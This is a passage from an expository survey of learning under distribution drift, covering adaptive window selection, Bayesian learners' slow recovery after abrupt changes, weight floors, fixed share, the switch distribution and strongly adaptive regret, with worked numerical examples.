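The mistake count is useless as a signal of drift if the labels are noisy, because every rule then makes many mistakes even when nothing changes. The learner can't estimate the drift directly either, because it sees only one example from each step's distribution. One email from yesterday and one from today aren't enough to tell whether the relation between words and spam has changed. Until recently, the general guarantees therefore depended on a limit D that someone had to supply in advance.

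Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed this requirement. Their algorithm compares the last r examples with the last 2r, starting at r = 1:

1. For every rule in the class, take its error rate on the last r examples and on the last 2r. The distance between the two windows is the largest difference for any rule.
2. Compare this distance with an allowance for noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√r.
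3. If the distance is within the allowance, double r and repeat.
4. If it is larger, or if the data run out, stop and use the rule with the fewest mistakes on the last r examples.

To carry out step 1 without checking the rules one by one, the learner flips the labels of the newer r examples, leaves those of the older r unchanged, and looks for the rule with the fewest mistakes on all 2r. If some rule makes few mistakes on this mixture, it fits the older examples but gets most of the newer ones wrong, so the old and new examples must contradict each other.

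Suppose a spam filter judges messages that contain a certain phrase, and its only two rules are "spam" and "not spam". The distance between two windows is then the difference between their shares of spam. Of the messages with the phrase, 5% were spam until 150 messages ago, and 70% have been spam since. The allowance is 1/√r, about three standard deviations of the difference that chance alone would produce at the current share. The table shows the expected shares.

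| r | Spam share, last r | Spam share, last 2r | Difference | Allowance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.18 | Double |
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.13 | Double |
| 128 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.09 | Stop, use 128 |

The filter uses 128 of the 150 messages that have arrived since the change, and it classifies the phrase as spam.

The method needs no estimate of the drift because the learner only has to decide whether a longer window would be better. Doubling the window from r to 2r steps reduces the noise bound by about 29%. It increases the error from drift by at most the distance between the two windows, which the learner can measure because both windows contain many examples. If the distance is small, the longer window does not worsen the error bound. If the distance is large, some distribution in the last 2r steps must have differed from the current one by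 more than the noise bound at r. Any longer window also includes that distribution, so its drift error bound is at least as large and it cannot be much better.

With high probability, the error above that of the best rule is at most a constant times the smallest value, over all windows r, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{r}} + \max_{t<r} \text{dist}(P_T, P_{T-t})$$

plus a very small term for having tried several windows. Here P<sub>T</sub> is the current distribution of inputs and labels, and dist is the largest difference in error rate that any rule shows between two distributions. If the drift per step is at most D, this gives the rate (vD)^(1/3), as if the learner had known D. If nothing drifts at all, it improves to √(v/T). With v = 10 and a million examples, that is about 0.003, compared with 0.1 for a learner that has been told D = 0.0001 and therefore always uses 1,000 examples. Mazzetto and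 Upfal also proved that no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Their guarantee depends on how far past distributions are from the current one, which can be much less than the sum of the changes between steps. In one of their examples, two small groups of inputs swap labels at every step. The distribution moves by D each time, but no past distribution is further than D from the current one. The learner can therefore use all its past data, and its error approaches a constant times D, instead of the D^(1/3) that earlier methods guaranteed.

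However, the constants in the proof are large. The error guarantee includes 21 times the noise bound. Even if that bound were only √(v/r), the guaranteed limit on the error rate for v = 10 would exceed 100% for any window shorter than about 4,400 examples. The proof also sets the allowance at four times the noise bound. With a noise bound of 1/√r, the spam filter would keep its whole history until about 200 messages had arrived since the change. A practitioner would probably choose a smaller allowance by experiment, just as users of ADWIN, a popular change detector based on a similar comparison, tune its sensitivity setting.

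The method also assumes that the examples are independent and that the learner can find the rule with the fewest mistakes, which takes too long to compute for many classes. Mazzetto and Upfal showed that an approximate search still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one. The noise bound also has to be known in advance and hold for every distribution. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, removed this requirement for a related task, estimating how often each of many items occurs. For example, an online shop may want to know the current popularity of its products while its range keeps changing. The older method needs to know the number of products k and uses a noise bound of order √(k/r). With 10,000 products and 10,000 recent sales, that bound is 1, which is too large to be useful. If 100 products account for nearly all sales, the real noise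 is closer to 0.1. Mazzetto's algorithm estimates the noise from the sales themselves and compares each longer window with the shorter ones it has already accepted.

### Rules that stay still and then jump

Biologists use the term "punctuated equilibria" for the theory that species stay almost unchanged for long periods and then change quickly. Aberlé, Quinn and Saday (2026), in *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water*, apply this idea to learning. They divide time into n periods, and an opponent decides when each new period begins. The data within each period are independent draws from one distribution. The labels are noise-free, and the learner is not told when the periods begin or how many there are.

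If each period may have its own rule, an opponent can force about nv mistakes over T steps, up to a factor of order log T. The lower bound is about 0.32nv. To come close to it, the learner starts a new copy of a standard predictor at every step and combines the copies' forecasts, giving more weight to those that have recently done well. One copy started when the current period began, so all its data follow the current rule.

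Rare jumps cause fewer mistakes than steady drift with the same total movement. Suppose v = 10 and the rule changes completely ten times in 100,000 steps. There are then 11 periods, and the rate nv ln T gives about 1,300 mistakes, ignoring constants. If the same total movement is spread evenly over all steps, D is 0.0001, and the rate √(vD) gives about 3,200 mistakes. If the stream is a hundred times as long and the total movement is still ten, the estimates rise to about 1,800 mistakes for jumps and 32,000 for steady drift. Under steady drift the learner's data are always slightly out of date, whereas after a jump the learner can learn the new rule once and use it for the rest of the period.

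Aberlé and colleagues devote most of their paper to the case in which one rule holds throughout and only the distribution of inputs jumps. Old examples remain correct, but whether this makes learning much easier depends on the class of rules. The table shows the quantity that replaces nv for three classes, all with a VC dimension of 10, over 11 periods.

| Class of rules | One rule throughout | A new rule in each period |
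|---|---|---|
| Up to five intervals on a line | 110 | 110 |
| Linear rules with nine inputs | 100 | 110 |
| Any labeling of ten separate items | 10 | 110 |

If the rule is fixed, a learner classifying ten unrelated items needs to see each label only once, even if the common items change. For intervals, a fixed rule is no easier than one that keeps changing, because the opponent can always choose inputs from the region where the learner is still unsure. For example, suppose a fraud filter with a single threshold has learned that payments of $100 are legitimate and payments of $200 are fraudulent. In the next period, the opponent chooses only payments between $100 and $200. Once the filter has learned that the threshold is between $140 and $150, the opponent chooses only payments in that range, and so on. This can force about four mistakes in each period of 10,000 steps even though the rule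 never changes, so the logarithmic factor is also unavoidable for thresholds.

These results assume that at each time some rule in the class is right. If none is, a sudden change in the distribution of inputs can change which rule fits best even though the true relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The learner then has to adapt as it would if that relation had changed.

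## A Bayesian learner after a single abrupt change

A learner that uses Bayes' rule to weigh a few fixed hypotheses can be very accurate while the data are stable but very slow to recover after a change. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 for 1,000 tosses and 0.3 after that. The learner considers only these two values, gives each a prior probability of 0.5, and assumes that one of them holds throughout. That assumption is its only mistake, since each value is correct for part of the sequence.

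### A thousand tosses to undo a thousand

Each head adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to the log odds in favor of 0.7, and each tail subtracts the same amount. In the first period, the log odds therefore rise on average by

$$0.7 \times 0.847 - 0.3 \times 0.847 = 0.339 \text{ nats per toss}$$

After 1,000 tosses, the learner's log odds that the coin favors heads are about 339, or odds of 10<sup>147</sup> to 1. Once the coin changes, tails are as common as heads used to be, and the log odds fall by an average of 0.339 per toss. The learner therefore needs about another 1,000 tosses to return to even odds, though chance typically shifts this by 100 tosses in either direction.

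The forecast stays close to 0.70 for most of the delay, while the log odds are well above zero, and then drops to 0.30 within about 20 tosses. Before the drop, the learner's log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the coin by 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.339 nats per toss, or about 339 nats in total. This per-toss excess is the relative entropy between the two distributions, which is also the rate at which the log odds move toward the right hypothesis.

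Over all 2,000 tosses, a forecaster who always said 0.5 would have lost only 165 nats more than someone who knew the coin's bias at every toss. The learner is at most 0.69 nats behind the better of its two hypotheses, but each hypothesis is wrong for 1,000 tosses and loses 339 nats more than someone who knew the bias.

The delay grows in proportion to the time before the change. After 10,000 tosses with a bias of 0.7, the learner needs about 10,000 more to recover and loses about 3,390 nats. The prior has little effect. A learner that starts out 99.9% certain of 0.3 begins with log odds of −6.9, which shortens the delay by only 20 tosses.

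The two periods are equally long only because the hypotheses mirror each other. If the candidate biases are 0.5 and 0.9, and the coin is fair for 1,000 tosses before its bias becomes 0.9, the delay is about 1,390 tosses. If the bias instead changes from 0.9 to 0.5, the delay is about 720 tosses. Evidence for the fair coin accumulates faster because tails are rare under a bias of 0.9, so each one is strong evidence against that bias.

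### A learner open to every bias

The learner would still be slow if it considered every bias from 0 to 1 instead of only two. With a uniform prior over these biases, its forecast of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), a rule due to Laplace. This is almost exactly the fraction of heads so far, so it changes slowly after many tosses. The forecast falls to 0.5 about 1,000 tosses after the change and comes within 0.05 of 0.3 after about 7,000.

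The table compares the two learners, assuming heads come up in exactly the expected proportions. The extra loss is measured in nats from the change onward, relative to a predictor who knows the coin's probability of heads.

| Tosses since the change | Two hypotheses: forecast | Two hypotheses: extra loss | Uniform prior: forecast | Uniform prior: extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.70 | 169 | 0.57 | 110 |
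| 1,000 | 0.50 | 338 | 0.50 | 165 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 339 | 0.43 | 221 |
| 7,000 | 0.30 | 339 | 0.35 | 294 |

The learner with the uniform prior does better at first because its forecast starts to move immediately. It then keeps adding extra loss long after the other has recovered, and its total extra loss also approaches about 339 nats. The totals match because both learners end up at 0.3, and each one's extra loss is roughly what forecasting 0.3 throughout would have added on the first 1,000 tosses.

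The uniform-prior learner also becomes more certain as it sees more tosses. At the change, its posterior has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.014. After 1,000 more tosses, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.011, so the true bias lies 18 standard deviations from the mean. In *BAM*, Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022) attribute the slow adaptation to this narrowing. Bayes' rule reduces the variance of the posterior on average, and a narrow posterior moves little in response to new data. But a learner ought to become less certain and learn faster when its environment changes. The average is over the data the learner expects, so a surprising observation can widen some posteriors. When a learner estimates the mean of normally distributed data with known noise, however, the posterior narrows by the same amount whatever the data are.

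In one example, a coin's bias moved up and down between 0.2 and 0.8 in a cycle of 100 steps, with 15 tosses at each step. Ordinary Bayesian updating settled on the average bias with a very small posterior variance, even though the coin's bias only passed through that value.

### What it means not to forget

Nassar and colleagues quote a remark by Monton from 2002 about learners of this kind: "Such a Bayesian never forgets." Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their definition of forgetting doesn't refer to accuracy on old tasks, which is the usual measure. They ask whether a learner's forecasts stay the same, on average, when it learns from data that contain nothing new to it. Its own predictions are such data, so the test has three steps:

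1. Record what the learner predicts about the future.
2. Generate data from those predictions, and let the learner update on them as if they were real.
3. Average the updated predictions over all the data it might have generated, and compare the average with the original.

Any difference counts as forgetting. Sanati and colleagues proved that this difference is always zero for an exact Bayesian learner, even if all its hypotheses are wrong.

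In the coin example, suppose the learner gives a weight of 0.8 to a heads probability of 0.7 and a weight of 0.2 to a heads probability of 0.3. It then forecasts heads with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. A head would raise the weight of 0.7 to 0.56/0.62 = 0.903, and a tail would lower it to 0.24/0.38 = 0.632. Under the learner's own forecast, the average new weight is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.632 = 0.8, the weight it started with. The average always equals the starting weight because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of each observation and the average multiplies by it again.

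The theorem allows for large changes in a learner's beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a fair coin lands heads ten times and then tails. The tail may surprise a learner, but it doesn't make the learner forget, because the learner had already accounted for that possibility. A learner that ignores all data doesn't forget either, so zero forgetting doesn't show that a learner predicts well.

After a real change, this kind of memory becomes a handicap. The theorem covers data that follow the learner's own predictions, which the coin no longer produces. The learner still gives the 1,000 old tosses full weight, which would be right if the coin's bias had never changed. It also keeps only the number of heads and tails, since order is irrelevant for an unchanging coin. When both counts reach 1,000, the learner has no record that most of the heads came early, which is the one fact that would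 reveal the change.

Learners that update only approximately, such as neural networks trained by gradient descent, do forget by this definition, and Sanati and colleagues found that some forgetting helps them. They trained small networks on an unchanging regression task, varying the momentum and the number of parameters. Training was fastest at intermediate levels of forgetting. Networks that forgot little adapted slowly, and learning became unstable in those that forgot a great deal. The task had only 40 data points, but Sanati and colleagues also report no simple relation between forgetting and training speed for other architectures and larger data sets.

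### A floor under every hypothesis

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) proved a general version of the coin example in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. After a single shift, a Bayesian learner may have regret proportional to the length of the data, even if its prior includes both the old and the new distribution. Regret here is measured against a benchmark that uses the correct distribution at each step.

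Their proof uses a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4 for the first two thirds of T tosses and 1/4 for the last third. The last third is too short for the learner to return to even odds, and the expected log odds at the end still favor the old hypothesis by ln 3 × T/6, or about 0.18T. Easley and colleagues calculate the loss as if the learner had forecast 0.5 throughout the last third, which gives a regret of at least T/23. Because the forecast stays near 3/4, the regret is about four times as large. For 3,000 tosses, the two regrets are 131 and 549 nats.

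Their remedy is a small change to Bayes' rule. After the usual update at step t, the learner adds 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis and rescales the weights to sum to one:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde\lambda_{t+1} + 1/t^2}{1 + K/t^2}$$

Here λ̃ is the weight after the ordinary update and K is the number of hypotheses. No weight can now fall much below 1/t². For the coin, the weight on 0.3 after 1,000 tosses is about one in a million instead of one in 10<sup>147</sup>. The log odds against it are ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, and the learner returns to even odds after 13.8/0.339 ≈ 41 tosses.

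| Tosses before the change | Delay, ordinary Bayes | Extra loss (nats) | Delay with the floor | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 34 | 27 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 339 | 41 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,390 | 54 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 339,000 | 82 | 28 |

When nothing changes, the floor adds some loss at each step because it keeps returning weight to false hypotheses, and this loss is roughly proportional to the size of the floor. The total loss would grow in proportion to the length of the data with a constant floor, and with the logarithm of that length with a floor of 1/t. With a floor of 1/t², the total stays bounded, because the sum of 1/t² over all steps never exceeds 1.65. The delay after a change depends only on the logarithm of the floor, so using 1/t² instead of 1/t only doubles the delay, from about 20 tosses to 41 in the example.

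Easley and colleagues proved that, if there are no shifts, this learner's regret stays below a constant with high probability. If the data consist of n intervals, each with its own distribution from the learner's set, the regret is O(n log T). By Sanati and colleagues' definition, the learner now forgets. Suppose the floor is 0.1 and the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. After one toss that follows the learner's own forecast, the average weight on 0.7 is (0.8 + 0.1)/1.2 = 0.75, so the learner loses a little confidence even though it has seen nothing unexpected.

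Because the floor shrinks over time, the learner in effect treats change as less and less likely. Fixed share, an older method, redistributes a constant fraction of the weight at every step. *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* (2019) reports that even an ideal observer that allows for change takes longer to switch if it expects changes to be rare.

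A floor can only help the learner return to hypotheses already on its list. If the coin's bias changes from 0.7 to 0.5, heads and tails become equally common and the log odds don't drift in either direction. The ordinary learner keeps forecasting 0.7 for a very long time, which adds an average of 0.087 nats to its loss per toss, and the forecasts of the learner with the floor wander between two wrong values.

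### Why full memory can win

A learner that never forgets is hard to beat when nothing changes. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives a general bound. The total log loss of a Bayesian mixture exceeds that of any one of its hypotheses by at most ln(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. The ln 2 bound for two hypotheses is a special case. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the learner loses at most about 6.9 nats by not knowing in advance which is best, however long the data run.

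Easley and colleagues show how much such a constant matters under competition. In their market, investors repeatedly divide their wealth among assets, each of which pays out for only one outcome, such as "heads". The price of an asset is the average fraction of wealth that investors put into it, weighted by their wealth. Suppose two investors each own half of all wealth, and the first puts 70% on heads while the second puts 50%. The price of heads is then 0.6. If heads comes up, the first investor's wealth is multiplied by 0.7/0.6 and the second's by 0.5/0.6. The price cancels out of the ratio, so the first is now 1.4 times as rich as the second. Over many rounds, the logarithm of the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's equals the second's total log loss minus the first's, plus the logarithm of the ratio of their starting wealth.

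An investor keeps a lasting share of the market only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. An investor who knows the true probabilities has a small expected regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, about half a nat for a coin. A Bayesian with a finite prior that includes the truth keeps its regret within a constant of this investor's, because its wealth is the same as if it had divided its money among its hypotheses at the start and let each invest alone. With K equally weighted hypotheses, it always has at least 1/K of the wealth of an investor who started with the same amount and knew the truth.

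The learner with the uniform prior over biases has a regret of about ½ ln T, which is excellent in most of online learning. In a market with a coin that stays at 0.7, however, a learner with the two hypotheses 0.7 and 0.3 would typically be 26 times as rich as the uniform-prior learner after 10,000 tosses, and about 260 times as rich after a million. The uniform-prior learner's share of the wealth goes to zero even though its forecasts become almost perfect.

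If the coin instead changes after 1,000 tosses, then by the time the ordinary two-hypothesis learner has recovered, its wealth is less than one part in 10<sup>130</sup> of what the learner with the floor has. From then on their forecasts are nearly identical, so the gap stays the same. The ordinary learner still "survives" by the formal definition, since its regret exceeds its competitor's by only a constant, but that constant is more than 300 nats. Because the definition concerns infinitely long runs, a learner can satisfy it despite any loss that happens only once.

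### Small errors in the prior or the update

The Bayesian learner's advantage depends on its prior including the exact truth. Easley and colleagues proved that if the truth is missing, the learner's regret is proportional to T and it loses its entire market share to any no-regret learner (one whose regret grows more slowly than T). This happens because the posterior converges to the closest available hypothesis, and the learner then incurs a constant loss at every step.

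Suppose a learner has settled on 0.72 for a coin whose bias is 0.70. Compared with an investor who knows the bias, it loses 0.00098 nats per toss. After 10,000 tosses it has lost 9.8 nats and has about 1/18,000 of the investor's wealth. The learner with the uniform prior overtakes it after roughly 3,500 tosses, because the uniform-prior learner's loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses.

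A Bayesian whose nearest hypothesis differs from the true probability by ε typically keeps a large share of the wealth for a time of order 1/ε² against a competitor with constant regret, and of order 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows with √T. In one simulation, heads had probability 0.7, and the Bayesian's hypotheses were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Its competitor's options included 0.7, and it chose among them with UCB, a standard rule that favors options with a good record and adds a bonus for rarely tried ones. The competitor gained nearly all the wealth over a million steps, but the Bayesian held at least half of it about half of the time during the first 10,000.

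Arithmetic errors can also harm a Bayesian learner. Easley and colleagues considered one that at each step gives the new observation slightly too much weight and its previous log odds slightly too little, or the reverse, with equal probability. The errors average to zero, but they still make the learner gradually forget old observations. If the error is 10%, each step multiplies the old log odds by 0.9 or 1.1. One step of each kind multiplies them by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so the influence of an old observation halves about every 140 steps. Easley and colleagues proved that such a learner never converges and concluded that its regret is linear in T.

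This does little harm when the error is small. In the coin example with a 10% error, a rough calculation puts the log odds for the true hypothesis above 40 about four fifths of the time and below zero about one step in a million. The regret may grow in proportion to T, but too slowly for most users to notice. The faulty learner would also adapt faster after a change, within a few hundred tosses instead of 1,000, because the error has already erased most of its old evidence.

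### Falling back on a no-regret learner

The floor doesn't help a learner whose hypotheses are all wrong. For this case, Easley and colleagues propose running a no-regret learner alongside the Bayesian on the same data. The investor follows the Bayesian at first but tracks how much better the other learner would have done. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the investor switches to the no-regret learner for good. The threshold grows roughly with √t, so chance fluctuations rarely cause a switch. If the prior includes the truth, the probability of a switch within T steps is at most 1/T, and the expected regret remains constant. In the worst case, the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

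These guarantees concern long-run growth, and in practice the switch can come very late. With the two-hypothesis learner, a horizon of 2,000 tosses and the uniform-prior learner as the fallback, the threshold is 373 nats at the end. The gap between the two learners is widest then, at about 170 nats, so the investor stays with the two-hypothesis learner throughout the delay. If each period lasts 10,000 tosses, the switch happens only about 8,000 tosses after the change, and the fallback is a full-memory learner that has hardly begun to recover. A learner that has settled on 0.72 when the truth is 0.70 falls behind so slowly that the switch would take about 200 million tosses.

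## Switching between predictors when the best one changes

The best predictor for a stream can change even when the stream itself does not drift. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, give an example from Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. They ran two models that predict each character of the book in turn and then learn from it. The first-order Markov model predicts a character from the one before it, and the second-order model uses the previous two.

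The second-order model has more probabilities to estimate. If the book contains 80 different characters, the first-order model has 80 × 79 = 6,320 of them, and the second-order model has 80 times as many. The first-order model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point its total log loss is some 40,000 bits lower. After that the second-order model predicts better.

Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's forecast by its posterior probability, switches far too late. The posterior depends on each model's total loss since the start of the book, so the average follows the first-order model until the second-order model has made up its deficit, at about 310,000 characters. Over the preceding 210,000 characters, the second-order model's loss was 40,000 bits lower, or 0.19 bits per character, and averaging gained almost none of this. Van Erven and colleagues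 call this the catch-up phenomenon. It has the same cause as the Bayesian learner's slow recovery after the coin changed, except that Wilde's prose stays the same and only the ranking of the models changes.

Averaging is still guaranteed to lose at most one bit more than the better model, but it never does better than that model. After 310,000 characters, both models have lost 40,000 bits more than a forecaster who used the first-order model for the first 100,000 characters and the second-order model after that, so averaging is at least 40,000 bits behind too.

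The two models are crude, as van Erven and colleagues acknowledge, and much better ones exist for English text. They argue that the pattern is still common, because simple models tend to predict better when data are scarce and complex ones when data are plentiful.

### A prior over sequences of models

The switch distribution keeps Bayes' rule but changes the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is now a list of models and the times at which to switch to them, such as "first-order from the start, second-order from character 100,001". The learner puts a prior on all such lists, updates it by Bayes' rule, and averages the lists' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

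The usual guarantee is that the learner's total loss exceeds that of any list by at most minus the logarithm of the list's prior probability. Suppose the prior gives a total probability of one half to lists with exactly one switch, and divides it equally among all 310,000 possible times and all four pairs of models. The best list for *Dorian Gray* then has a prior probability of 1/2 × 1/310,000 × 1/4, so not knowing it in advance adds at most about 21 bits to the loss, compared with the 40,000 bits that using it saves.

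Instead of going through the lists one by one, the learner can pool the probabilities of all lists that use the same model at the current step, because those lists predict alike from there on. The running time then grows only in proportion to the number of steps times the number of models. On the novel, the switch distribution predicted like the first-order model at the start and like the second-order model almost as soon as that model became better.

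Switching also bears on an old trade-off in statistics between finding the true model and predicting well. Bayesian selection eventually finds the true model if it is among the candidates. But when ever more complex models only approach the truth, Bayesian predictions can improve more slowly than those of methods such as leave-one-out cross-validation, which often fail to settle on the true model when there is one. Van Erven and colleagues proved that, under broad conditions, the switch distribution both finds the true model and predicts at the best possible rate.

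In *Learning with Random Learning Rates*, Blier, Wolinski and Ollivier (2018) trained neural networks in which each unit had its own randomly chosen learning rate. They made several copies of the output layer that learn at different speeds and weighted them using the switch distribution, which they chose because it responds quickly when the ranking of the copies changes. On a standard image task, a small network trained this way classified 88.1% of images correctly. Ordinary gradient descent reached 90.2% with the best of seven learning rates, and Adam, a popular training method, reached 78% with its default settings. None of their runs failed to learn. These scores do not show how much the switch distribution contributed, since the random learning rates inside the network were also new.

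### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, had already built a simpler method for the same problem. Their fixed share algorithm keeps one weight per expert and does the following at each step:

1. It predicts with the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.
2. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, and rescales the weights to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule.
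3. Every expert passes a fraction α of its weight to the other experts, in equal parts.

With N experts and weights w̃ after the second step, the third step is

$$w_i = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_i + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\,(1-\tilde w_i)$$

No expert's weight can now fall below about α/(N−1). For the coin that changes from 0.7 to 0.3 after 1,000 of 2,000 tosses, with two experts that always forecast 0.7 and 0.3 and α = 1/1,999, the log odds against the 0.3 expert can never exceed ln 1,998 = 7.6. After the change, these log odds fall by an average of 0.339 nats per toss, so the learner gives the two experts equal weight again within about 22 tosses instead of 1,000.

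The loss bound follows from the same argument as for the switch distribution. Fixed share is a Bayesian average over all possible sequences of experts. The prior probability of a sequence is 1/N for the first expert, α/(N−1) for each switch and 1−α for each step without one. The learner's regret against a sequence with k switches in T steps is at most minus the logarithm of the product:

$$\ln N + k\ln(N-1) - k\ln\alpha - (T-1-k)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

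The best choice of α is the actual share of steps with a switch, k/(T−1). The bound then becomes

$$\ln N + k\ln(N-1) + (T-1)\,H\!\left(\frac{k}{T-1}\right)$$

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) is the binary entropy in nats. The first term is the price of not knowing the first expert, the second that of not knowing which expert comes next at each switch, and the third that of not knowing when the switches happen. For the coin, N is 2 and k is 1, so the bound is 0.69 + 0 + 8.60, or about 9.3 nats. Plain averaging has a regret of about 339.

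This figure assumes that someone has set α correctly. The table shows the bound for two experts and 2,000 steps with other choices.

| α | No switch | One switch | Ten switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.7 | 12 | 116 |
| 0.0005 | 1.7 | 9.3 | 78 |
| 0.005 | 11 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 103 | 106 | 133 |

A rate α that is far too low adds only a few nats per switch, while one that is too high adds about α nats at every step. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) describes the algorithm as a blend of two extremes. At α = 0 it is Bayesian averaging. In the paper's version, where an expert may also receive back some of the weight it gives up, α = 1 restores the starting weights at every step, so the learner learns nothing.

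There are two ways to avoid guessing α. The first is to learn it from the data. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows that this adds no more loss than estimating the bias of a coin does, roughly half the logarithm of T, or about 4 nats for 2,000 steps. However, the memory needed grows with the number of experts times the number of steps. The second is to shrink α over time, as the 1/t² floor does. Koolen and de Rooij give a version of this. They also cover experts with a natural order, such as coin biases from 0.01 to 0.99, where a move from 0.70 to 0.71 should be more likely than one to 0.20.

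This scheme works particularly well with log loss. For losses between 0 and 1, Herbster and Warmuth also describe a variant in which an expert gives up weight only when it incurs loss. The variant's regret depends on the loss of the best sequence of experts instead of the number of steps, so a long stretch in which one expert predicts perfectly adds nothing to the regret.

### Copies of one learner with different memories

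Fixed share, like the 1/t² floor, helps only if some expert is good after the change. Hazan and Seshadhri avoid this limitation in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization* by using learners as experts. They observe that ordinary online learners, which aim for low regret against one fixed choice, converge to the average of the choices that were best at different times. The uniform-prior learner did this when it forecast 0.5 after equal periods at 0.7 and 0.3.

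Follow-the-Leading-History starts a new copy of the learner at every step. The copy started at step i has seen only the data from step i onward, so the copies have different lengths of memory, and their weights determine how much the combined forecast relies on each length. In a common version, the new copy at step t gets weight 1/t, and the older copies' weights are multiplied by (t−1)/t so that the total stays 1. Under log loss, the combination's total loss from step i through step t then exceeds that of the copy started at step i by at most ln t, whatever i is. This bound is the sum of ln i, from the copy's starting weight of 1/i, and ln(s/(s−1)) for each later step s up to t, from the reductions in its weight.

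Suppose we copy the uniform-prior learner, and the coin's bias changes from 0.7 to 0.3 after 1,000 tosses. Over the next 1,000 tosses, the copy started at toss 1,001 loses about 2.8 nats relative to someone who knows the new bias. The combination loses at most ln 2,000 = 7.6 nats more, so its total is about 10 nats, compared with 165 for a single uniform-prior learner. The result is nearly the same if the coin becomes fair, because the possible biases don't have to be listed in advance. If the coin never changes, the combination loses at most 7.6 nats more than the copy started at the first toss.

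Running 2,000 copies at toss 2,000 is wasteful, and running a million would be impractical. Hazan and Seshadhri therefore retire most copies early. In the version used by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*, the number of steps a copy runs is four times the largest power of two that divides its starting step. A copy started at an odd step runs for 4 steps, one started at step 1,008 for 64, and one started at step 1,024 for 4,096. Only 22 copies are running at toss 2,000. For any stretch of time, at least one copy started in its first half is still running at its end. After the change at toss 1,000, the learner relies mostly on the copy started at toss 1,024, which missed only the first 23 tosses after the change.

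Keeping only a few copies increases the regret, because the combination has to move from one copy to the next as copies are dropped. For losses with enough curvature, the regret on any stretch is of order log T with all the copies and log² T with only a few. *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, the shorter version of the same work, reports that log T is the best possible order.

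### Regret on every interval

These guarantees hold for every interval at once. Hazan and Seshadhri call the corresponding score adaptive regret. It is the learner's largest regret over any interval, measured against the best fixed choice for that interval. The full-memory learner that faced five zeros and then five ones had no regret overall, but its adaptive regret is five, which is its regret over the last five steps.

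For losses without curvature, such as absolute error, adaptive regret is a weak requirement. Even with one fixed target, no learner can guarantee regret below order √T, so none can guarantee less than that on the worst interval. With a million steps, √T is 1,000, so a learner could be wrong 1,000 times in a row without violating the guarantee. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) therefore makes the requirement depend on the interval's length τ. On every interval of length τ, a strongly adaptive learner has regret close to the best achievable in τ steps, typically √τ times a logarithmic factor.

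Their method turns any learner into a strongly adaptive one. It divides time into blocks of length 1, separately into blocks of length 2, then 4 and so on, and runs a fresh copy of the learner on each block. At step 2,000 only 11 copies are running. A copy on a block of length L starts with a weight of about 1/√L. At each step its weight rises or falls in proportion to how much better or worse it did than the combination, scaled by 1/√L, so copies on short blocks gain influence faster than copies on long ones.

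Any interval splits into a few blocks. For example, steps 1,001 to 2,000 split into ten blocks with lengths 1, 2, 4, 16, 512, 256, 128, 64, 16 and 1. If the regret on each block is proportional to the square root of its length, the total is proportional to the sum of those square roots, about 71, compared with √1,000 ≈ 32 for a single learner started at step 1,001. The ratio between the two stays below a constant however long the interval is, because the block lengths grow and then shrink at least as fast as powers of two.

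The proven constants are much less favorable. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound for an interval of τ steps includes the term 40 log(s+1) √τ, where s is the interval's last step. Near step 1,000,000, this term exceeds the largest possible regret on any interval shorter than about 300,000 steps. Later methods have improved the order from √τ log T to √(τ log T), according to *Dual Adaptivity* (2025).

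Strong adaptivity also requires full feedback. Daniely and colleagues proved that no learner can be strongly adaptive if it observes only the loss of its own choice, like a spam filter that never finds out whether the messages it blocked were spam. To notice that another option has become better, the learner must keep trying it, and frequent trials add a lot of loss if that option is bad most of the time. If the trials are rare, a short period when the option is good can end before the learner notices.

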